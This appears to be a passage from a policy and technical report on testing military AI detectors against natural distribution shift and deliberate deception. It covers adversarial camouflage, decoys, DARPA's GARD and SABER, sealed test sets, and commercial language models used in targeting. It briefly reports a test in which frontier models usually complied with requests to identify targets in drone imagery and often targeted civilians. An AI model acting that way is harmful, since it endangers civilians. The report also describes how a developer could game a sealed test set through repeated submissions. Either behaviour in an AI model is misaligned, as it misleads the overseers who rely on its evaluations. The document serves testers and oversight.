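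That floor depends on how finely the tester has divided the conditions. If B is woodland, its 40 percent might be an average of 70 percent at the edge of the woods and 10 percent deep inside them. An opponent who works this out can go deep into the woods, where the detector does far worse than the reported minimum. Untested conditions matter most because they have no reported minimum. The developer may not know about a weakness there, and the opponent may discover it by accident when its vehicles survive in one place more often than in others.

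When an opponent can choose the conditions, testers should also divide their effort differently. If 1,000 test images match the usual mix, only 50 come from B, and the accuracy there is uncertain by about 14 points either way. With 500 images from each condition, the uncertainty falls to about 4 points for B and rises only from about 2 to 3 for A. A test set that matches peacetime frequencies efficiently estimates the peacetime average, but it gives the least information about the conditions an opponent would look for.

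### Whether one kind of robustness predicts another

Most of the evidence suggests that training a model to withstand deliberate attacks does not also prepare it for snow and new terrain, or vice versa, though there are exceptions. A tester therefore can't rely on one set of tests to infer the results of the other.

Researchers usually test deliberate attacks with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to make a model fail. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared models' robustness to such perturbations with their effective robustness on the re-collected version of ImageNet, a natural shift. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. The correlation across models was near zero (−0.05), compared with 0.24 for robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur. On another test set, made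 up of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, some models trained to resist perturbations did exceed their predicted accuracy, one of them by 22.7 percentage points.

The low figure for corruptions is partly a result of averaging. Taori and colleagues found that some corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) selected groups of corruptions that were more predictive than the standard benchmarks. But training on a corruption that predicts natural robustness doesn't necessarily improve it. The models that Taori and colleagues tested gained little on the natural dataset shifts from training with altered brightness or blur.

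*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) is the largest recent comparison of object detectors and covers 61 of them. The researchers measured each detector's ordinary precision, its worst score under any of a long list of simulated corruptions, and its score under attacks calculated with full access to the model. Detectors with higher ordinary precision also tended to do better under corruption, but robustness to attack had no clear relation to either measure.

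However, the lack of a relation between robustness to corruption and robustness to attack is weak evidence. Simulated fog and some kinds of motion blur defeated almost every detector, so the worst-case corruption scores were all very low and varied little. The researchers caution against drawing conclusions from that comparison. They also tested 76 models that label every pixel of an image. Among those, ordinary accuracy, robustness to corruption and robustness to one type of attack tended to rise together. Another common type of attack made nearly all of them fail completely.

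For the pixel-labelling models, scores under simulated corruption also closely tracked scores in real bad conditions. This need not contradict Taori and colleagues, who compared effective robustness, because raw scores can rise together when some models are better in general.

Larger models and more training data help to some extent. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on altered photographs and measured how often a model got an altered image wrong after getting the original right. This rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and about 13 for each tenfold increase in model size, but it was still about 10 percent for the best model. Many of the alterations were ordinary corruptions or changes of artistic style, and none was computed to fool a particular model,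 so a determined opponent would probably succeed more often.

Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on images partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. It learned to cope with new arrangements of the shapes but not with new colours. A detector trained on an enemy's camouflage from last year could fail in the same way if the enemy changes the colours. Six human volunteers stayed above 93 percent accuracy on these images at every level of difficulty, though the task was easy and had ten classes.

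Training against attacks can also be a poor way to prepare for bad weather. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns how natural conditions change an image, then trains a classifier on the hardest of those changes. On some tasks in difficult natural conditions, classifiers trained this way were 20 to 30 points more accurate than classifiers trained to resist small perturbations.

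Other results are more favourable. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for bird recordings. Hofmeijer and colleagues' review of object detection cites work in which training on perturbed images made a network rely more on shape and less on texture, which helped it under other shifts.

The mixed results may have a common explanation. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature that a tiny deliberate change can destroy may still survive blurring or compression. Making a model ignore such a feature may therefore remove something useful. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes that earlier work treated robustness to attacks and robustness to distribution shift as a trade-off. Its own theory suggests that the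 effect of one on the other depends on how strongly a shortcut predicts the label in the training data and on how easily the model can separate the classes. A developer can't know in advance whether defending against attacks will help or hurt under natural shifts on a new dataset, so a buyer should ask for separate results on natural shifts and on deliberate attacks.

### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy usually can't alter the pixels inside a detector, so it has to alter what the sensor records. Most published tests of such changes use toy cars or simulated images. *R-PGA* (2026) reports tests of six camouflage patterns, each designed to defeat detectors, on a 1:24-scale model car. The researchers took about 1,200 photographs for each pattern and ran YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, on them. The table gives the detector's average precision, where 1 is perfect.

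| Car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Least effective pattern | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pattern most affected by light | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Most effective pattern | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The most effective pattern did far more harm than most natural shifts do, but all six were least effective in low light. Camouflage designers also face distribution shift, because a pattern that works in the conditions they planned for may fail in others.

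*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested whether camouflage designed against one detector would also work on others. On edited photographs, the camouflage reduced the other detectors' average precision by at least 47.1 percent. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it only partially.

Replacing the model may give better protection. Taori and colleagues tested their models on photographs that other researchers had selected because one network, ResNet-50, got them wrong. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on them. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on these images, so the images were hard mainly for ResNet-50 and weaker networks. An opponent that had learned which conditions defeat an old detector might similarly find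 that many of them don't defeat a better one, and would have to search again. But these were ordinary photographs that happened to fool one network, and a pattern designed to fool detectors may be more likely to fool the new one too.

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (2026), Di, Cai and colleagues at the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology in China covered a full-sized Peugeot 307 with a pattern and photographed it outdoors from the ground and from a rooftop. Several common detectors did worse on the camouflaged car, but the effect was much weaker than in simulation. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in the pattern when it was transferred to the car, to the outdoor surroundings and to the detectors' robustness.

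The pattern had been designed for a different model of car, so a better-funded opponent might achieve more. Even so, a tester shouldn't use figures from toy cars as estimates for real ones. Di and colleagues describe their test as the first to measure a fully covered real vehicle, and one car is not enough to establish a typical loss.

Ordinary military camouflage, designed to deceive people, also affects detectors. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) tested volunteers and a small detector on images of people in camouflage clothing. The detector's confidence was generally lower for the people that volunteers found harder to spot, although the match was poorer at close range.

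*AI – Resistant Camouflage*, from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, concludes that the Belgian army's new camouflage clothing had a negligible effect on a detector. In a photograph from the clothing's launch in 2022, the detector assigned about the same confidence to the soldiers as to the defence minister. But this was a single photograph of people at a presentation, and camouflage has little chance to work when nobody is trying to hide.

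There are fewer public measurements of decoys than of camouflage. Camouflage mainly lowers recall, because the detector misses real vehicles, while decoys lower precision. Suppose a detector finds 18 of 20 launchers with no false alarms. The enemy then sets out 40 decoys, and the detector labels 30 of them as launchers. Its recall is still 90 percent, so a test report that gave only recall would not show that precision had fallen from 100 percent to about 38 percent, or 18 correct alarms out of 48.

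A decoy that a sensor cannot distinguish from a launcher causes a form of concept shift, because an image that used to mean "launcher" now often means "decoy". Retraining on that sensor's images cannot separate the two. The operator needs another sensor, or evidence of what the object does over time.

### What GARD and SABER set out to measure

GARD was DARPA's four-year programme to develop defences against deception. Its 2019 announcement defines two scores, which use the model's accuracy in four situations:

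- *N*: no attack and no defence
- *P*: attack, with no defence
- *B*: attack, with an existing defence
- *M*: attack, with the new defence

share of lost accuracy recovered = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

improvement over the existing defence = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 90 to 20 percent, an existing defence raises it to 40, and a new one raises it to 70. The new defence has recovered 50 of the 70 lost points, a fraction of 0.71, and its gain is 2.5 times that of the existing one. For these two measures, DARPA's goals for images were 0.3 and 1.3 in the opening phase, 0.7 and 2 in the middle phase, and 0.95 and 3 at the end. In the example, the final goals would require accuracy above 86.5 percent during the attack.

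These scores depend on the attack as well as the defence. The programme relied on published attacks, including ones that appeared while it was running, so a defence could meet every goal and still fail against a method an enemy had kept secret. DARPA planned at least one physical test in each phase. It wanted defences to cope with attackers who knew everything about the model, could only query it, or had no access to it. Attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets were out of scope.

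DARPA's *GARD* summary lists the programme's public tools, including a testbed for defences and a set of images of physical attacks, but gives no scores showing how well the programme met its goals. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March that the programme was due to wind down that fiscal year, and that DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

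In March 2025, DARPA presented SABER, a 24-month programme that covers complete military systems. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that earlier demonstrations were mostly in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. According to DARPA's *SABER* summary, the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

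Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out a score for the red team:

*R* = 1 / (*θ_P P* + *θ_T T* + *θ_C C*)

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, both rescaled, and the weights *θ* add up to one. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 8 kilometres per hour, *P* is 0.4. If the weights are equal, *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.3, then *R* is 2.5. If *C* doubles, *R* falls to 2.0.

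Including time and cost is sensible because they help determine which distributions an opponent can bring about. The score also measures the effect on the mission, so an attack that fools the camera without slowing the vehicle doesn't change *P*, while a small perception error that makes the vehicle stop changes it a lot.

Bastian shows a decoy and a camouflaged target only as hypothetical examples. DARPA's public pages on SABER describe the plan but give no results. Part of the programme is classified, so some results may never become public.

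### What limits the opponent

An opponent who deliberately creates a shift faces expense and other disadvantages. Di and colleagues cite the high cost of covering even one car. Patterns designed to fool software are often brightly coloured, which makes a vehicle easier for a person to spot. Camouflage also works best on something that stays still. Van der Burg and colleagues point out that movement makes a well-hidden object conspicuous to both people and machines.

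In the two-condition example, too, if B is dense woodland, an army that moves 60 percent of its encounters there has given up much of its use of roads and open ground. It may accept that for missile launchers, which can hide until they fire, but not for supply trucks that have to make deliveries every day. Low accuracy in woodland therefore matters more for detecting launchers than for detecting trucks. A detector that finds nothing may still be useful if fear of it keeps vehicles off the roads.

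It is harder to deceive several sensors at once than to deceive one. TNO's *ACROSS* describes how militaries search with radar, infrared and optical systems, which record different properties of an object. Suppose a camera detects 90 percent of vehicles and an infrared sensor detects 80 percent. If their misses are independent and an alarm from either counts as a detection, together they detect 98 percent. Camouflage that cuts the camera's rate to 30 percent but doesn't affect the infrared sensor would lower the combined rate only to 86 percent.

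However, the two sensors' misses may not be independent, because thick woodland can hide a vehicle from both. Counting an alarm from either sensor also adds their false alarms together. DARPA considered simultaneous attacks on several sensors realistic enough to include in GARD's later phases, although as of 2019 nobody had published such an attack.

Many failures in military perception systems occur without an opponent causing them. The Air Force's experimental missile detector reportedly failed after a change of sensor and viewing angle, and radar networks lost most of their accuracy when civilian vehicles appeared in new scenes. A developer who spends the whole budget on defences against paint designed to fool the detector may end up with one that fails in rain.

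Weaknesses to natural conditions are also the easiest for an opponent to exploit. Waiting for snow is easier than designing a pattern to fool the model, and it requires no knowledge of the model. Civilian findings about which natural conditions do the most harm therefore remain useful in war, because they indicate what an enemy is likely to try first. But a tester should discard the civilian estimates of how often those conditions occur.

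### Fraud and spam

Some civilian developers face opponents who adapt. Spammers change their wording when a filter starts to block it, and they can open an account with the email provider to check which messages arrive. Card thieves change the size and timing of their purchases. Zimmerli and colleagues mention similar evasion of content filters and malware detectors.

Developers in these fields cope mostly by spotting opponents' new tricks quickly and retraining their models. They can test a model on data from the month after its training period, which include some of the opponents' responses to earlier filters. They learn more from how fast accuracy falls and how long a repair takes than from a single accuracy figure.

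A variation on the two-condition example shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose a new trick lowers a detector's accuracy from 90 to 40 percent until the developer repairs it, and the opponent finds another trick every 30 days. Average accuracy is 80 percent if each repair takes 6 days, but 40 percent if it takes 30.

A developer needs labelled examples to repair a system quickly. Email users report spam, and cardholders dispute payments they didn't make, so a civilian developer can get many examples within days or weeks. A payment company can also let a small random sample of suspicious payments through to learn how many were genuine. A military developer may wait months for a few confirmed cases, and a commander can't let suspected missile launchers go just to collect labels.

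Spammers and thieves also earn money only by using their tricks, which exposes each trick to the people who run the filters. An army can store a new form of camouflage until a war starts. An opponent's best ideas may therefore first appear in combat, when the developers of a military detector have no record of earlier attempts to learn from. The closest substitute in peacetime is a red team whose methods the developer hasn't seen. Testers would need to record how much each new trick reduces accuracy, how long the operators take to notice it, and how long the developer takes to repair the model.

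## How secrecy and field conditions limit testing and monitoring

A developer can't repair a detector until someone notices that it has failed. In the civilian cases, the person who noticed was often an outsider, such as a rival researcher or a school official with cameras on the buses. Classification keeps most outsiders like these away from military systems by restricting sensitive information to people who have a security clearance and need it for their work.

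### What classification removes

Researchers found many faults in civilian datasets by re-examining data that others had collected. Lekhak and colleagues discovered that the American landmine images had swapped labels. Outside researchers showed that vehicles in MSTAR's radar images could be identified from the ground around them. A classified image set may contain similar mistakes, but far fewer people can look for them. If each reviewer has a 5 percent chance of spotting a flaw and they work independently, at least one of 100 reviewers will almost certainly find it, but a group of five has only a 23 percent chance.

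Replication catches other problems. The two CLIP papers reported baseline scores that differed by 13 points, and a reader of only one would have had no reason to doubt its figure. A classified detector may have only one set of results. A second contractor with clearance could repeat the test, but someone would have to pay for it, and the first contractor may not want to give its model to a competitor.

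A comparison across several sites, like the one in the pneumonia study, would need data from several test ranges, services or allies, each with its own rules about who may see it. Exchanging scores instead of images would help only if everyone measured the same thing. The conflicting figures for Project Maven may be measures of different things.

Waymo's recall reports give the date, the cause and the number of vehicles for each fault, so a competitor can check its own cars. There seems to be no public equivalent for military target recognition. Publishing one would also help an enemy learn which conditions to exploit. An armed force could still share full reports with cleared developers, and publish only the number of failures caused by software, bad labels or operator error.

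### How a sealed test set wears out

One clear benefit of keeping test images secret is that a vendor can't train on them, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them from the web. The Pentagon's testing manual relies on this when it tells testers to withhold an independent test set. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends that testers also help divide the data into training and test sets. Secrecy also hides from an enemy which conditions the testers never tried.

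However, a sealed set wears out with use, even if nobody leaks an image, because every score that testers return gives the developer some information about it. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 80 percent. On 200 test images, the standard deviation of each score is about 2.8 points, so the best of the 20 will probably score about 85 percent by luck. In general,

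best score ≈ *p* + *m* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of test images, and *m* is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100.

| Versions submitted | Expected best score on 200 images | Expected best score on 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 84.4 | 80.9 |
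| 20 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 87.1 | 81.4 |

The formula assumes that the versions make independent errors. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, so picking the best one usually inflates the score by less than the formula gives.

A developer who combines what it learns from many scores can do much more damage. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no for each image. The developer submits programs that answer at random, though each always gives the same answer for the same image, and reverses the answers of any program that scores below 50 percent. Nearly every program is now slightly better than chance on the sealed images. If *k* of them vote, the majority will be right on a share of about

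Φ(0.8 × √(*k*/*n*))

where Φ is the area under the normal curve up to that value. With 200 images and 200 submissions, the vote scores about 79 percent. It has learned nothing about launchers and would get 50 percent on new images. An honest contractor wouldn't do this, but ordinary tuning can have a weaker form of the same effect, because the developer keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the ones that lower it.

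Reusing large public test sets seems to have done less harm than this arithmetic might suggest. Models that do well on ImageNet's original test photographs, which researchers have reused for years, also tend to do well on the re-collected ones. But ImageNet has 50,000 test photographs, while a sealed test set for a rare launcher might have fewer than 200. Frequent updates also use up a small set quickly. If a developer retrains a detector every month and testers check each version, they will use the set 12 times a year.

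Testers can limit the number of submissions, return rounded scores, or hold back some images for a single final test. They could also return only a pass or fail, but then the developer wouldn't know what to fix. Telling the developer that its detector misses vehicles under snow reveals part of the test, but it is also the most useful feedback the testers could give. They should probably give it and collect new snow images for the next test.

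### Field data and the National Academies study

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, examined what the service could take from commercial practice. It drew mainly on the feedback loop that driverless car companies use to find and fix faults. To copy that loop, the Air Force would need aircraft that record their sensor data in a form suitable for training, along with the model's outputs, and send both back. Programme offices would therefore have to include recording in the requirements for the aircraft and its sensors. The committee also wanted simulators that could quickly reproduce a new threat or an unexpected change in conditions.

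Many commercial products for this work assume a constant, high-bandwidth connection, often to a commercial cloud. The committee said this assumption fails in most places where the Air Force operates, especially in a crisis or a war.

Much of the difficulty comes from the amount of data. A drone that recorded video at 5 megabits per second for ten hours would produce 22.5 gigabytes, which would take 50 hours to send over a link of 1 megabit per second. Sending only small pictures of 200 objects that the drone detected, at 50 kilobytes each, would take 80 seconds.

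The short transmission leaves out every vehicle the detector missed, so analysts could use it to estimate precision but not recall. Also sending 1,000 randomly chosen frames, at 200 kilobytes each, would take about 27 minutes and might let analysts find some of the misses. If targets are rare, though, most of those frames will contain none.

To cope with poor links, the National Academies committee proposed doing some of the retraining and testing in the field, on local computers and with trained staff. Each base would later send its model updates to a central system, an approach known as federated learning. This reduces the need for a constant link, but bases that retrain separately will have different models, and a good test result for one may not apply to another. The committee said that a model retrained in the field needs regression testing, which checks that it can still do what it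 did before. It also warned that new data can make a model much worse if the data are corrupt or an enemy has tampered with them. A forward unit may also have very few confirmed targets for testing a retrained model.

The National Academies committee reported in 2023 that it knew of no off-the-shelf product that met these needs. The committee had heard from at least one large supplier, the chip maker Nvidia, which provided the study's diagrams of the feedback loop. Suppliers may have closed some of the gap since then.

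The committee also found that the Air Force itself had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and maintaining it after fielding. The few examples it knew of, such as Project Maven, added AI to systems already in use, outside the normal acquisition process. It found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the department, and recommended giving that authority to one senior official.

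### What the Pentagon's guidebooks ask for

The February 2025 guidebook tells testers to ask whether the data cover the whole intended mission and are statistically representative of it. It also warns that representativeness may be "counterproductive" if a system has to work well in situations that almost never happen, because a representative test set will contain very few of them. The guidebook recommends a data card for each dataset, listing where, when and why the data were collected, how developers altered them, and any known limitations.

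The guidebook recommends monitoring a system by comparing its recent inputs with the training data and investigating any change in performance. This may require recording equipment that no single mission needs, so testers have to justify giving it weight and power that engineers would rather use for something else. The guidebook also raises the question of whether the staff and equipment from the original tests will still be available to check the system after fielding.

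Contractors may treat their training data as valuable intellectual property, especially synthetic images. The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of disclosure, so the buyer can weigh the price of more information against the cost of extra testing. If testers can't run the model separately from the rest of the system, they should look for known weaknesses, such as large errors after small changes in the input. They can do some of this with simulation and red teams.

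The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers military machines that act physically on their own. It lists the realism, availability, security and adequacy of data among the main problems. The guidebook, which describes itself as "not a directive", includes recommendations for continuous testing, further tests after the military has accepted a system, and runtime assurance (monitoring a system's behaviour while it operates).

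Neither guidebook is binding, but the February one cites a binding Pentagon instruction. The instruction requires checks on models and their data throughout their lives, and formal approval, called accreditation, for a specific use. When the guidebook came out, the Pentagon had issued no official guidance on how to meet that requirement for data, and the armed services had published no procedures for machine learning models. A programme office therefore had to check its data without an agreed standard for deciding whether it had done so.

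Contracts could provide some of the missing information. *Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 assessment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns of "hidden AI", meaning learned components that testers and users don't know are in a system. It recommends contract terms that require developers to disclose how they designed the system and which parts use AI. It also recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of the environment and the enemy. A contractor would then be less able to choose a simulator that suits its own detector.

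### Fewer people to check the results

The Pentagon's operational test office sets testing policy and oversees major programmes, while the armed services have their own test teams. The cuts to the office that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025 therefore left fewer independent people to examine test results, but didn't stop the tests. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

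According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), GAO found that the testing office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, while the number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. The actual change in workload was probably smaller, since the office hadn't filled all 126 posts before the cuts, and staffing later partly recovered, as Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported. Military Times (2026), which carried the same story, adds that as of May 2026 the office had not sent Congress a required report on how the reorganization had affected testing.

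GAO concluded in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and, for some programmes, without the necessary expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". This risk matters most for a classified detector, because no journalist or university laboratory can test it instead.

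In its earlier report on weapon testing, GAO made 13 recommendations for improvement, such as involving testers in acquisition strategy, testing in repeated rounds and getting continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026.

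In November 2026 the Pentagon changed the name of its Chief Digital and AI Office, which had received some of GARD's testing tools, to the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now named only its two top officials. Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't confirm who was running the Maven Smart System. An outsider who found a fault in Maven would no longer know whom to tell, though a soldier or supplier might have an internal contact.

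### Commercial language models in targeting

US forces now also use general-purpose language models in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. This task differs from finding a vehicle in an image, but as with pretrained vision models, the buyer can't inspect the training data to see which test cases are new to the model.

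If testers build an exercise from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a language model could answer well from memory, because its training data probably includes a great deal about that campaign, including which targets the US chose and what happened afterwards. Testers could then learn little about how the model would handle a new war. They would do better to write new cases and keep them secret. They should also run the model on government computers, because sending the questions to a vendor's servers would let the vendor see them.

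Some useful tests need no knowledge of the training data. Testers can invent a military facility and ask the model about it, since any details in the answer must be made up. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which models gave invented answers about non-existent things up to 94 percent of the time. Those models are old, so the figure shouldn't be applied to current ones. Testers could easily repeat the test on each new model, though.

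Testers also have little time, because the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. Testers must check 300 cases without finding an error to show that the error rate is below about 1 percent, by the statistical bound RAND applied to driverless cars. If each case takes an analyst an hour, four analysts could finish in about two weeks. An error rate of 1 percent would still put about ten wrong entries in a list of 1,000 targets.

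In May the department raised the number of companies authorized to supply leading models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company released four models a year, testers would have to evaluate 32 models a year and would need many new test cases.

The same strategy set up a board that can waive testing requirements not in statute. Departmental manuals and instructions are not statutes, so the board could presumably waive the rule about a withheld test set. Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of many of the old barriers long overdue, but they object that the department hasn't built matching capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance (evidence that a system is reliable and controllable) one of its four aims, but it named no office to provide it and directed no money to it.

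Unlike secret detectors, commercial models have public versions that outsiders can test. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked such models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied and often targeted civilians. A military version may have different instructions and safeguards, so the result doesn't establish how it would behave, but it gives military testers a specific fault to look for.

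Approving a model for one task at a time would also help. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* argues for accrediting models for specific uses rather than approving them for general use. The Pentagon's existing instruction requires this in principle. A model that is good at summarizing reports would then need a separate test before anyone used it to rank targets.

### Sharing access without releasing the data

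Some of this secrecy is unnecessary for security. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* invites academics, nonprofits and companies to help build a varied collection of military test cases. Outsiders could use public cases to find general weaknesses, while the government would keep a second set secret and use it to decide what to buy.

Ukraine has gone further by letting companies work with real battlefield data inside a system it controls. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their models. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to UNN's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*. One aim is to improve detection of Shahed-type drones.

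A separate platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds about 5 million images and video frames from the war. They come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors and show tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access, under an agreement in August. Ukraine had announced a similar partnership with Germany in April. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, explains that up to 12 British defence companies will be able to train models without the data leaving Ukraine's protected system.

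This arrangement allows some of the comparison and outside checking that classification prevents. Many companies can work on the same images, and if Ukraine gives them a common test, it can compare their models fairly. Someone outside the original team may also notice bad labels or a shortcut. *Får digital tilgang til russisk våpenteknologi* (Nordmo, 2026) describes TrophyLab, a service through which Ukraine also shares information about captured Russian weapons. This information could help developers build accurate 3D models of vehicles that rarely appear in photographs.

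The public performance figures are still hard to interpret. Antoniuk cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's statement that systems trained on the Avengers data help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Calculating that share requires knowing the total number of targets, including those nobody saw. The ministry may be counting only targets that people later confirmed, in which case the true share is probably lower.

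The collection may also be less varied than its size suggests. Five million consecutive frames, at 25 frames per second, would be only about 56 hours of video. The Avengers images are surely much more varied than that, but many will still be near-duplicates. Ukraine should therefore hold back whole places, units or periods for testing instead of dividing the images at random.

All the images also come from one war. The first technology from the British partnership will help guard a defence site in Britain against protesters as well as spies. The people, buildings and behaviour at the site would differ from those at the front, so a model trained at the front would need a local test however well it performed in Ukraine.

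For models used in Ukraine itself, the steady flow of new combat data makes it possible to replace test sets that have become less reliable through reuse. The defence ministry could withhold each month's images from companies, score every company's current model on them, and release them for training a month later. The ministry would also see how quickly each model was losing accuracy as the war changed.

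## What can be concluded from a few labelled examples

Few testers have a supply of fresh combat images like Ukraine's. They are more likely to have a few dozen labelled pictures of the relevant system and a large unlabelled archive. Statistical methods can extract more information from both, but the most useful methods need a random sample, which is hard to get for an opponent's equipment.

### The margin of error on fifty images

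Suppose a detector recognizes 40 of 50 targets. Its score is 80 percent, but a detector with a true accuracy of 70 or 88 percent could easily get the same score. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

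Here *p* is the score, *n* is the number of images and *z* is 1.96. For 40 out of 50, the interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent.

A simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 69 to 91 percent, which is close to the Wilson interval. But if the detector finds 10 targets out of 10, the simpler formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval is 72 to 100 percent. The Wilson interval allows for misses that the sample didn't include, just as the bound for a fleet with no deaths allows for a death rate above zero.

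Splitting the images by condition makes the intervals wider. Suppose 25 of the 50 images show clear weather and 25 show snow, and the detector gets 22 and 18 of them right. The intervals are 70 to 96 percent for clear weather and 52 to 86 percent for snow. These results fit a true gap of 37 points, but they also fit a detector that is slightly better in snow, so the observed 16-point gap doesn't establish a weakness in snow. If the tester then divides the snow images by terrain, a group might have only ten images, and a score of 8 out of 10 fits any true accuracy from 49 to 94 percent.

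To measure an accuracy near 80 percent to within 3 points, a tester needs about 680 independent images for each condition. Halving that margin takes about four times as many.

### Many pictures of the same vehicle

Both formulas assume that each image is an independent trial. But pictures of one vehicle share its paint, its damage and often its background, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one picture will probably miss it in the others.

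They describe the overlap with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if the result on one picture carries no information about the result on another picture of the same vehicle, and 1 if all the pictures of a vehicle succeed or fail together. With *m* pictures of each vehicle,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information. For 500 images of 10 vehicles, with 50 images of each vehicle and a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same vehicle, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 500 images therefore carry about as much information as 20 independent images.

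| Images | Vehicles | Equivalent independent images | 95% interval around a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 20 | 58–92% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 20 | 58–92% |
| 500 | 50 | 91 | 71–87% |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 76–83% |

Increasing a set of 500 pictures of ten vehicles to 5,000 pictures of the same ten adds almost no information, whereas spreading the original 500 pictures over 50 vehicles gives more than four times as much information.

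The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and ten vehicles are too few to estimate it well. A tester can avoid having to estimate it by calculating one score per vehicle and treating the ten scores as the data. The same reasoning applies to anything else that images share, such as a flight or a day's weather. If every snow picture comes from one afternoon, the tester has observed one snowfall and cannot calculate how much results vary between snowfalls.

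Researchers can easily overlook that frames from the same recording may not be independent. *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at TNO of vehicle detectors on video of a road junction in Eindhoven. The tests used 60 labelled frames from each of four 15-minute recordings, and the significance tests treat the frames as independent. But one waiting car can appear in several frames, and the result for dry night conditions comes from a single night.

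### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled images is to use its average confidence on them. This works only if the model is calibrated in the new conditions. The satellite-image models that Lehmann and colleagues tested were not calibrated under heavy simulated cloud.

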